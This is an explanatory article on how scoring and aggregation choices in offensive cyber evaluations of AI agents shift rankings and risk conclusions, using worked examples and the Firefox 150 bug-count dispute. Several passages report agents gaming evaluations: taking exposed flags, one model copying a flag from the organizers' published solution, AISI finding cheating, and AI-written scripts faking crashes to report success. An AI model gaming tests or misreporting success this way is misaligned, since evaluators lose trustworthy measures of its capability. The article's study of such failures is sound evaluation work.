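# How Scoring and Aggregation Choices Change the Conclusions of Offensive Cyber Evaluations

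## What an offensive cyber evaluation scores and what is concluded from it

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack computers. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and security firms run them too, partly because anyone who can find a weakness can either repair it or exploit it. The system under test is usually an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with tools, typing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. A run produces a log, and sometimes a recovered secret or a written list of security holes. Evaluators have to convert these outputs into a score. They, or the journalists and officials who read their results, then draw a conclusion from the score, such as that one model outperforms another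 or that a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection.

### The kinds of test and what each one yields

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a system that the designer has deliberately left vulnerable. Each attempt is scored as a success or a failure. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how agents cope with deceptive material in such tasks, favors the format because a flag is either right or wrong, whereas success in open-ended security work may depend on judgment or reporting style, and because any number of agents and people can attempt the same puzzle. The tasks are less realistic, however, since the flags are artificial and the puzzles do not come from production systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that the agent has an explicit target, which a real intruder often lacks, and that published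 solutions may have been in the model's training data.

Other tests use flaws that are already public, many of them listed in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. The agent has to reproduce each flaw or write an exploit for it, and the result is again a success or a failure for each vulnerability. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) credits the benchmarks BountyBench and CyberGym with running exploits against both the vulnerable and the patched version of a program. An exploit that works only on the vulnerable version has very probably hit the intended flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this type. Worried that the model had seen the answers, OpenAI then assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. While working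 on those, Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had yet reported, which a success rate on known flaws would not count. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) points out that such tests also leave out lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine to the next.

A cyber range is a simulated network used to test lateral movement, in which an attack takes many dependent steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, built one called The Last Ones, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The raw result is how far each run got, and AISI reports the average number of steps completed. For Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted route, the published result is a count of full successes. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed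 run with their safeguards off, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12. A success rate over completed runs leaves out any runs that broke off.

A penetration test is more open-ended. The owner of a system invites an attack on it and wants a report of everything the testers found. An agent therefore produces a list of findings, or reported vulnerabilities, which may mix serious vulnerabilities with trivial ones, mistakes and duplicates. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) used this format to compare an agent called ARTEMIS with human professionals on a live network. This format gives evaluators much more to count than a CTF does. When Conde and colleagues had security researchers list the vulnerabilities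 in a small web application from a CTF-style collection, where the usual score is whether the agent gets the flag, the list contained 20.

Bug hunts test agents on real products, where nobody knows in advance what vulnerabilities exist. The security firm Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber, which gives the agent a verifiable goal on current off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the raw result as the number of goals reached, 86 of 226 for GPT-6 Astra compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes several of the new vulnerabilities separately.

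### From a run to a headline

An evaluator who holds the output of a run makes a series of decisions, and each one works on what the previous one left.

The evaluator must first split the agent's output into findings. If an agent reports the same faulty login check on three pages, that may be one finding or three. A finding is valid only if the report is true, someone can reproduce it, and the target was within the agreed scope. Conde and colleagues automate much of this. They list the vulnerabilities known to exist in the target (the ground truth) and have a language model compare each of the agent's reports with every entry. One report may match several entries, and several reports may match one entry. A matching algorithm then pairs reports with entries so that each entry earns credit at most once, and a duplicate (a second report of the same vulnerability) adds nothing. A report that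 matches no entry counts as false until an expert reviews it, even though it may describe a real flaw missing from the list.

Next, the evaluator decides how much credit each result earns. On a range, a run that stops at step 20 of 32 can earn no credit, credit for 20 steps, or something in between. The evaluator then weights findings by severity. Tests without findings often weight tasks by difficulty instead, which can mislead. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Extra points for Hard challenges would have rewarded a label that had little bearing on how often that model succeeded.

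Last, the evaluator combines the results across tasks and attempts into a single score, using a formula called an aggregation rule. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Both figures describe the same runs, but readers will judge the model differently depending on which one they see.

The designers of a CTF make most of these decisions when they choose to use a flag: one flag is one result, a correct string is valid, and a partial solution earns nothing. Some judgment is still needed, because a correct flag does not prove that the agent did the hacking the task was meant to require. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

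### Four conclusions that people draw

The most modest conclusion is a ranking of models. Only the order has to be right, so a scoring rule that is too generous to every model does little harm. The order is less clear when scores are close. In an AISI evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tier of a 95-task CTF suite, narrowly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's article on the evaluation, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, used "matches" in the headline and "edges out" in a subheading. A ranking can also depend on the scaffold, or harness, used with the models. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an inexpensive harness then closed the gap.

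When an evaluation compares AI with humans, the conclusion depends on which humans are compared. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November 2025 event in which the training company Hack The Box gave human-only teams and AI-assisted teams the same 36 challenges. Across the whole field, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. The only team to finish all 36 was human-only, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Whether AI or humans won therefore depends on whether one compares typical teams or the very best. Percentiles have the same weakness, because how impressive a rank is depends on who entered. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) mentions a benchmark of 200 competition problems on which Claude 3, a model from 2024, ranked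 above the midpoint of 1,176 human teams.

A trend compares scores over time, so the scoring rule has to stay the same. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling every 8 months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. The newer estimate is for 80% reliability, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a starting point in late 2024. AISI has since found that raising such token limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

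The most consequential claim is that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Developers publish frameworks that tie extra safeguards to these thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds mostly concern whether a model gives significant help to attackers with little expertise or carries out a whole attack on its own. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or that can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. This definition does not specify a percentage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary results, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra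 met it. The evidence combined benchmarks with expert-led tests, in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own suites and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty group. The two results are compatible because the targets differed. But someone still had to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems make "many", since neither can be determined from a score. The Forum itself advises that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that measuring capability alone cannot reveal risk, because practical constraints limit how often attackers would use a capability, and the harm varies widely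 between capabilities.

### One set of reports, three winners

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule alone can affect the result. Three agents test the same system. Agent A reports 10 low-severity findings, all valid. Agent B reports 3 critical findings and 5 invalid ones. Agent C reports 2 critical and 2 medium findings, all valid. A low-severity finding earns 2 points, a medium one 3 and a critical one 8.

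| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of valid findings | 10 | 3 | 4 | A |
| Severity-weighted points | 20 | 24 | 22 | B |
| The same, minus 1 point per invalid finding | 20 | 19 | 22 | C |

The agents' work is the same in every row. B scores 24 points (3 × 8) and C scores 22 (2 × 8 + 2 × 3) before any penalty. Deducting one point for each of B's five invalid findings moves it from first place to last. B falls behind C once the penalty exceeds 0.4 points per invalid finding, and behind A once it exceeds 0.8. Leaving the penalty out is also a scoring choice, because it sets the penalty for a false alarm at zero.

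Each row is useful to someone. The count is the right measure for a defender who wants to know how many repairs to expect, which is ten for A. An attacker may need only one good way in, so A's list is close to worthless to them, while B's offers three chances. The weighted sum is an imperfect guide even for the attacker, since it values five low findings above one critical finding. A company that buys such an agent has to pay someone to read the reports, and more than half of the time spent reading B's is wasted. C is the best choice for this company, at 5.5 points per report read, against 3 for B and 2 for A. Conde and colleagues have such buyers in mind when they write that evaluation "is not a neutral research activity". Using a rule that doesn't fit the purpose leads people to deploy the wrong system or discard a good one.

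Sometimes the scoring choice hardly matters. Suppose an agent D reports 3 critical, 2 medium and 10 low findings, all valid. D wins every row of the table and would win with any other positive weights and any penalty, so there is no need to test alternative weights. C still comes out ahead on points per report read, since D earns 50 points for 15 reports, or about 3.3 each. Yet a buyer who reads only D's critical and medium findings gets everything that C offered and one more critical flaw.

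## Deciding what counts as one finding

In the earlier example, an agent reports a faulty login check on three pages of a web application. Suppose all three pages call the same function, and a company runs the application on five servers. The agent has then made three reports of one root cause, which affects five hosts and gives an intruder fifteen places (3 × 5) to get in. Fixing it takes one code change if a developer repairs the function, or three if they patch each page. The flaw would normally get one entry in the CVE catalogue, or none if the company wrote the application for its own use. Each count is reasonable for some purpose, and the evaluator's choice among them can change an agent's total by a factor of fifteen.

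### Crashes, causes and catalogue entries

Automated bug hunts often count crashes, because software can sort crashes without anyone studying what caused them. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gives each crash a signature made of the type of fault and up to three function names from the trace the program leaves when it fails. Crashes with the same signature count once. One defect can still produce several signatures if the agent reaches it by different routes. These duplicates stay in the count because tracing every crash by hand would take too long. On a challenge built from the PDFBox library, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced eight signatures, Sonnet 4.6 seven and Opus 4.8, the best model overall, four. Haiku may have found more bugs, or reached the same bug by more routes. The final score gives credit for at most three signatures per challenge, so the three models tie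 on this one.

Counting unique crashes can greatly overstate the number of bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced part of the output of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash, back to the actual bugs. One bug could count as some 500 "unique" crashes under the criterion used by AFL, a popular fuzzer, and as about 46 under a fingerprint of the call stack (the chain of functions running at the time). About 16% of the fingerprints from one bug also appeared in crashes from another, so fingerprinting merges different bugs as well as splitting single ones. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both errors in tests of firmware fuzzers. These errors also matter when ranking fuzzers. In the 2018 experiment, a fuzzer called AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

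*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts findings by cause, treating two reports as duplicates only if one minimal fix would block both. A language model decides this from each report's explanation of the cause and a record of the crash, which the evaluators reproduce on fresh machines. The model correctly sorted 48 reproductions of ten known bugs into ten groups, whereas comparing call stacks would have produced 20.

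The CVE catalogue works on a similar principle. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommend separate entries for vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable". An organization should assign one entry if it cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, but two if it cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code. It may also merge or split entries later. CVE counts therefore depend partly on how the assigning organization handles doubtful cases. The rules also forbid entries for flaws planted for teaching or research, so an agent working on a practice application gets no CVEs, regardless of its skill.

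### Duplicates within a run, across runs and against known issues

After choosing the unit, the evaluator must decide where to look for duplicates. Suppose agent P finds the same four bugs in each of three runs, and agent Q finds three bugs per run, different ones each time. If the evaluator removes duplicates only within each run, P leads 12 to 9. Removing them across all three runs puts Q ahead, 9 to 4. If the software's maker already knew about six of Q's bugs and none of P's, excluding those six as well puts P ahead again, 4 to 3.

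Sheng and colleagues remove duplicates within a run and then discard the list of signatures, so a second run can earn credit for the same crash. Kim and colleagues remove duplicates within a campaign, meaning one agent's work on one target, but they also report a total of 146 distinct, previously unknown bugs across all their experiments. A per-run count suits someone who will run the agent once, but a pooled count is better for repeated runs. Removing known issues makes sense for a software maker looking for new bugs to fix, but it can distort comparisons of models over time, because the first model to test a product gets credit for the easy bugs and later models get none for finding them again.

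### Firefox 150: 271 bugs or three?

In spring 2026, Mozilla's figures for its Firefox browser led readers to very different conclusions about how many vulnerabilities an AI model had found. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 unique reports. They found the vulnerabilities over two weeks. Mozilla had encouraged them to submit their findings in bulk without validating each one. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the work led to 22 CVEs, with 14 high-severity bugs, and turned up 90 other bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* describes these 90 as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors.

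On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It mentioned the earlier 22 just before giving the new figure. The official security advisory, published the same day, credited Anthropic staff "using Claude" with three CVEs, one of high severity and two moderate (Mozilla, 2026).

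The security consultancy flyingpenguin noticed the gap. Its article *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) points out that the blog post and the advisory had agreed on 22 in February, when 112 reports became 22 CVEs, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If 271 had now become three, the ratio was 90 to 1. The article argues that either the yield had collapsed or Mozilla had quietly changed what it was counting. It rejects the possibility that the missing bugs are in the advisory's three "roll-up" entries, each of which covers many memory-safety bugs, because those entries credit Mozilla's engineers and fuzzing team, not Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* was milder. It concluded from the three CVEs credited to Anthropic that many of the 271 were probably minor or did not qualify for a CVE.

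Mozilla replied about two weeks after the announcement. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into roll-up entries, and its staff had run the model themselves. The three roll-ups cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because Mozilla also finds bugs through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, so SecurityWeek's guess was wrong. The three CVEs credited to Anthropic were for bugs its researchers had reported a couple of months earlier, separately from the Mythos effort. The critics' count of three therefore covers different bugs and cannot be used as a low estimate of the 271.

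The critics were right that the unit had changed from CVEs to bugs, but the number of CVEs depends on who reports the bugs. Mozilla normally gives each bug from an outside reporter its own entry, so the same 271 bugs could have produced far more CVEs if Anthropic had reported them. In the August advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla (2026) still grouped its own finds into four roll-ups, now titled "Internally found bugs", while giving a researcher at OpenAI five separate entries.

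| Unit | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bugs | 22 | 271 | 12.3 times as many |
| High-severity bugs | 14 | 180 | 12.9 times as many |
| CVEs credited to Anthropic | 22 | 3 | 86% fewer |

The high-severity row is the safest comparison because the line between security bugs and ordinary ones is blurry at the low end. Mozilla's "low" rating includes safe crashes, and some of the 90 leftover bugs from the Opus effort were also crashes. Leaving out the 11 low-rated bugs only reduces the 271 to 260. Even the harshest comparison, which treats all 112 earlier reports as equivalent to the 271, shows a 2.4-fold rise. The rise disappears only in the count of credited CVEs, which has little to do with what Mythos found.

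It is unclear how much of the thirteenfold rise is due to the model. Anthropic's researchers ran the first effort. For the second, Mozilla had built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, with many virtual machines working in parallel, each on a specific file. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. It had also tried Opus 4.6 in the new harness and found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, but it does not give a number. A count from Opus 4.6 in the same harness, on the same code and with the same effort, would largely answer this. The comparison is also biased against Mythos, because the bugs fixed after the first effort were no longer there for it to find.

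Mozilla's fuller account did not satisfy Davi Ottenheimer, the president of flyingpenguin. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Ottenheimer ran two cheaper models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in a custom harness and found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched bugs that Mythos had found. This result supports the view that the harness matters, but two matches are far too few to show that cheaper models could have found most of the 271.

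The 423 in that headline covers every security bug that Mozilla fixed in its April releases. It consists of the 271, another 41 from outside reporters and 111 more that Mozilla found internally. Roughly a third of the 111 also came from Mythos, but Mozilla fixed them in releases other than Firefox 150. Counting by month instead of by release would raise the model's total to a little over 300.

### Matching reports to a list

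A ground-truth list of the vulnerabilities in a test application, like the one in Conde and colleagues' May 2026 protocol, defines what counts as one finding for every agent. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in Firefox. The protocol's list has 108 entries across three test applications: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in xben-090, a small CTF-style application. If an entry is worded too generally, a report about any flaw of the same type will seem to match it. If it is too specific, a correct report can fail to match because the agent reached the flaw by another route.

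Conde and colleagues let the language model match one report to several entries, because reports are often too vague for an exact match and a strict judge would discard good ones. The matching algorithm then turns the possible matches into a count. Suppose the list for a small banking site has four entries: SQL injection (input that the database runs as a command) in the login form (V1), SQL injection in the search box (V2), a missing access check on bank statements (V3) and a weak password-reset code (V4). An agent files five reports.

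| Report | Possible matches |
|---|---|
| R1: SQL injection in the login form | V1 |
| R2: the site is open to SQL injection | V1, V2 |
| R3: a crafted username bypasses the login | V1 |
| R4: users can read each other's statements | V3 |
| R5: the server reveals its version number | none |

Four reports match an entry, but they can cover at most three different vulnerabilities, because the right-hand column lists only V1, V2 and V3. Pairing them in a careless order can give too low a count. For example, pairing R2 with V1 first leaves R1, R3 and V2 unmatched, for a total of two. A maximum bipartite matching is an assignment with the most possible pairs when each report and each entry can be used only once. Here it pairs R1 with V1, R2 with V2 and R4 with V3, for a total of three. No assignment can do better, since R1 and R3 both match only V1 and R5 matches nothing. Conde and colleagues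 use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to find the best assignment for longer lists.

The agent gets three true positives. R3 is a duplicate, R5 is a false positive and V4 is a miss. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, because the protocol leaves duplicates out of the formula. Someone who has to read all five reports might prefer to include the duplicate in the denominator, which gives 3/5 = 60%. Recall, the share of listed vulnerabilities that the agent found, is 3/4 = 75%.

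This method can give vague reports too much credit. R2 earned credit for the search box, though the agent may never have tested it. The method can also give too little credit, and Conde and colleagues warn that some apparent duplicates may be separate findings that the descriptions failed to distinguish. They tested the procedure on 50 reports that security researchers had already sorted, of which 25 matched different entries and 25 were false. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the judge, the procedure got about one report wrong on average, by calling a correct report a duplicate. That is a good result, but the sample contained no real duplicates, so the test does not measure how reliably the procedure catches them.

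### What merging the runs changed

Conde and colleagues tried the protocol on three systems. Two, Strix and PentAGI, are built for penetration testing, and each ran with four models. The third, the general coding agent Claude Code, ran only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the nine combinations attacked every application three times. PentAGI writes one long report at the end instead of a list, so language models had to split its report into findings before matching, and the number of findings depended partly on how they split it.

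When scores were averaged over single runs, Claude Code came first on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and on F0.5, which gives precision more weight. It also produced a relatively high number of duplicates, which these formulas do not penalize. Strix with Sonnet reported fewer vulnerabilities but also fewer false positives. PentAGI with Sonnet had the highest severity score and the most false positives.

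Pooling the three runs and removing duplicates left the overall ranking much the same, except that Strix with Sonnet overtook Claude Code for first place on F0.5. Strix with Sonnet found different vulnerabilities in different runs, so pooling nearly doubled its recall. PentAGI with Sonnet had a lower F0.5 after pooling than its single-run average because its false positives accumulated across runs. With only three runs per combination, the change in first place is weak evidence about which system is better. In single runs, the difference in F0.5 between Claude Code and Strix with Sonnet was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

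Some of the extra false positives in pooled results may come from the scoring. When three runs report the same real vulnerability, all three reports match the same entry and only one counts as a true positive. False reports match no entry, so each copy counts as a separate false positive. If an agent makes the same ten correct reports and the same two false ones in every run, its precision in a single run is 10/12, or 83%. Pooling three runs gives ten true positives and six false ones, which lowers precision to 63% even though the extra runs add no new reports. Evaluators can avoid this by merging repeated false reports too.

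### A workable rule and its hard cases

For most evaluations, a sensible default is to count two reports as the same finding if the smallest change that fixes the problem in one also fixes it in the other. Reviewers who can't tell should merge the reports. For a single-run score, the evaluator applies this rule within each run. For a score over several runs, the evaluator pools all the reports, both true and false, and applies the rule to the pool. The evaluator keeps known issues in the data and labels them, so anyone can count findings with or without them.

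The word "smallest" is needed because a big enough change can stop almost any attack. Security researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of similar tricks for escaping Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. Mozilla changed the browser's design to block the whole approach instead of fixing the reported problems one by one. If that redesign were treated as the fix, all the reports would count as one finding.

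The rule gives inconsistent counts when one flaw affects many hosts. If 40 servers have the same default password, that counts as 40 findings when an administrator has to change each password separately, but as one when correcting a shared template fixes them all. An agent that reports only this flaw would beat an agent that reports six different flaws by 40 to 6, or lose by 1 to 6, depending on how the company manages its servers. It is better to count one finding and publish the number of affected hosts next to it. The choice matters most on large live networks, like the one in the ARTEMIS study, where evaluators also had to decide which findings to merge.

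Flaws are harder to count when an attack chains several together. The CVE Program treats two conditions as one vulnerability if they depend on each other, as when one arithmetic error is the only way to trigger a memory error. Browser attacks usually combine separate flaws, such as a bug in the code that displays a page and another that lets the attacker out of the sandbox. Suppose an agent reports one attack that uses flaws A and B and another that uses A and C. Repairing A stops both attacks, so a rule that groups attacks by shared repair would count them as one finding and omit B and C, which still need repair. The evaluator should therefore split each chain into its separate flaws before applying the rule, which gives three findings here, and record the two working attacks separately.

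## Judging validity and pricing invalid findings

Once evaluators have a list of separate findings, they must decide which are real and how much to penalize the agent for the rest. They can compare a submitted flag with the correct one, check that an exploit stops working on the patched program, or ask an expert or a language model. Each of these checks accepts some invalid findings or rejects some valid ones. The ranking of agents stays the same only if these errors affect every agent about equally, which they often don't.

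### Correct flags without an attack

A string comparison almost never rejects a real solution to a CTF task, but it also accepts a flag that the agent read in an exposed file, remembered from training or copied from a published solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents CTF-Abacus, an auditing system built to measure how often this happens. The August 2026 audit covers 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public collections.

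CTF-Abacus puts the agent's commands and their outputs from each attempt's log in order, and a language model labels every step with a stage of attack. The system then finds the first step that actually exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the solve counts as genuine. If it came from the target with no exploit before it, the agent probably found it exposed. When the flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, a person decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed. Two models from different companies labeled all the logs separately. As a further check, security researchers judged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system on 93.5% of the solves it had judged genuine and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no exploit.

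The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Of these, 72.9% were supported by an executed attack, and another 10.9% by reasoning that a person could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases the flag was exposed, and in 17 the agent recalled it or looked it up. In one of the 17, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the official solution in the organizers' public code repository, and ordinary scoring counts the run as a success.

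Counting only executed attacks lowers every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points, and the overall success rate drops from about three quarters of attempts to just over half. That is a large correction to a claim about how capable these agents are. It matters less for a ranking, because the corrections for any two models differ by at most 5.2 points (22.6 − 17.4), so a model that leads by more than that on the combined score stays ahead. Many of the leads must have been smaller, since the correlation between the old and new rankings is only 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.88 on the Cybench collection but −0.06 on the Hack The Box collection, where the old and new orders are essentially unrelated. This is probably because the median model recovered 87% of the Hack The Box flags, and models bunched near the top of the scale change places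 after small corrections.

Whether to accept the derived flags is also a scoring choice. In one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models worked out the flag without running the intended attack. They get no credit under a rule that accepts only executed attacks, though a human player who solved the puzzle on paper would get full marks. Accepting derived flags raises the supported share to 83.8% and seems the better rule for puzzles that test analysis. The stricter rule is right for a claim that an agent can break into a running system.

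Evaluators can't solve the problem by deleting leaky challenges. Milner and colleagues found that in 40.3% of the challenges with at least one recovered flag, some models earned the flag and others did not. Only five challenges exposed the flag to every model. A simple filter that searched for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag also failed. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the ones backed by an attack, which is hardly better than picking at random. A person or a model has to read the whole log, so evaluators need to keep their logs.

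### Exploits that should fail after the patch

For known vulnerabilities, the exploit should work on the vulnerable program but not on the patched one. Skipping the run on the patched program is risky. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 cases in which AI-written scripts checked and reported whether they had triggered a vulnerability. The scripts reported success 17 times, but in 11 of those cases the same signal also appeared on the patched version. Some scripts forced a crash themselves, with a comment that this was to "simulate vulnerability". The built-in checks also missed four of the ten real reproductions. In one, the attack ran code on the target, but the script checked for a marker file that didn't exist. Thirty cases are too few for precise error rates, but an agent's own report of success is clearly poor evidence.

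Comparing against a patched version can also give wrong results. If the patched version also fixes a second bug, a crash caused by that second bug passes the test. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which uses this test, and labeled the materials of 338 (22.4%) as inconsistent. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both point to a different defect from the one in the reference crash report. An agent may still trigger the intended bug in an inconsistent task, so 22.4% is not the share of wrong scores, but a pass on such a task is weak evidence that the agent reproduced the intended bug.

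Real bugs can also fail the test if the evaluator runs the exploit only once. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a bug-finding competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, describes a flaw that crashed the program only on the second execution. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have accepted it, but systems that tested their own inputs only once discarded valid findings before submitting them. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) runs each exploit several times on both versions to avoid this problem. It also records how the patched program responds, which distinguishes a controlled error from a crash or timeout.

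A flaw that nobody knew about has no patched version, and many flaws, such as a missing access check, never cause a crash. The evaluator needs a judgment on whether such findings are valid.

### Experts, lists and language models as judges

Experts can assess any kind of finding, and they catch errors that pass every automatic test. Zhang and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write fixes for known vulnerabilities. Two experts read the 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests, and they rejected 20 (38%). One common error was to put a fixed limit on an endless loop instead of removing its cause. The model calls cost about $120, while the experts' reading took one person-week, so expert review is the first thing evaluators cut when an agent produces hundreds of findings.

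A ground-truth list saves most of the work of judging validity, but real vulnerabilities missing from it count as false reports, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a list has 20 entries. Agent G reports 12 of them and nothing else. Agent H reports 10 of them and 5 real vulnerabilities that are missing from the list. Scoring against the list ranks G higher, even though H found 15 real vulnerabilities and G found only 12.

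| | G: precision | G: recall | H: precision | H: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of 20 | 100% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Corrected list of 25 | 100% | 48% | 100% | 60% |

G scores higher than H on both measures with the original list. After the correction, H finds more and is just as precise. An incomplete list most underrates the agents that find vulnerabilities its writers missed, so the problem will grow as agents improve. The seven finalists in DARPA's competition found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and scoring against a fixed list would have counted all of them as false positives. The organizers could credit such finds because they awarded points for any input that reproducibly crashed the program, whether or not they already knew about the bug.

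Conde and colleagues use such a list in their protocol. They recommend that experts periodically review the new kinds of unmatched reports, add the real ones to the list and rescore everything automatically. The review has to cover every agent's unmatched reports. If a company reviews only its own agent's reports, it will raise that agent's precision and leave its rivals' real finds marked as false.

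A language model's accuracy as a judge depends heavily on the task. Matching a report to evidence about a known vulnerability is fairly easy. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and both errors were rejections of reports the researchers had accepted. A review of every match the model accepted in the full evaluation found only one mistake.

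It is harder to decide from the code alone whether an alert is real. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave this job to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injection flaws, where it could follow the attacker's input through the code, but far more of the weaknesses that don't show up this way. Sometimes it assumed protections that weren't there. A judge with these errors would favor an agent that reports classic injection flaws over one that finds subtler problems, whereas dismissing 22% of every agent's findings at random would barely change the ranking. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but evaluators should still check a judge's accuracy separately for each type of flaw.

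### Four ways to charge for an invalid finding

After separating valid findings from invalid ones, an evaluator can ignore the invalid ones, deduct a fixed amount for each, exclude agents that produce too many, or multiply the whole score by a factor that falls as accuracy falls.

Suppose every valid finding is worth one point. Agent E submits 20 valid and 20 invalid findings, and agent F submits 15 valid ones and no invalid ones. The valid share of each agent's findings, r, is 0.5 for E and 1 for F. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) multiplied scores by 1 − (1 − r)⁴. A simpler linear rule would multiply them by r.

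| Rule | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore invalid findings | 20 | 15 | E |
| Deduct 0.1 points for each | 18 | 15 | E |
| Deduct 0.5 points for each | 10 | 15 | F |
| Require at least 60% precision | excluded | 15 | F |
| AIxCC multiplier | 18.75 | 15 | E |
| Linear multiplier | 10 | 15 | F |

With a fixed deduction, E and F tie at 0.25 points per invalid finding, since 20 − 20 × 0.25 = 15. Both multipliers have the form 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, with k = 1 for the linear rule and k = 4 for AIxCC. E and F tie at k = 2, because 20 × (1 − 0.5²) = 15. The findings don't determine which k is right, so a claim that E beats F needs an argument for a k above 2.

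The result is much more robust if E submits only 2 invalid findings with its 20 valid ones. E then scores 18.2 points under the linear multiplier and almost 20 under the AIxCC multiplier, and E passes any precision floor up to 90%. F wins only if the penalty for each invalid finding exceeds 2.5 points, two and a half times the credit for a valid one.

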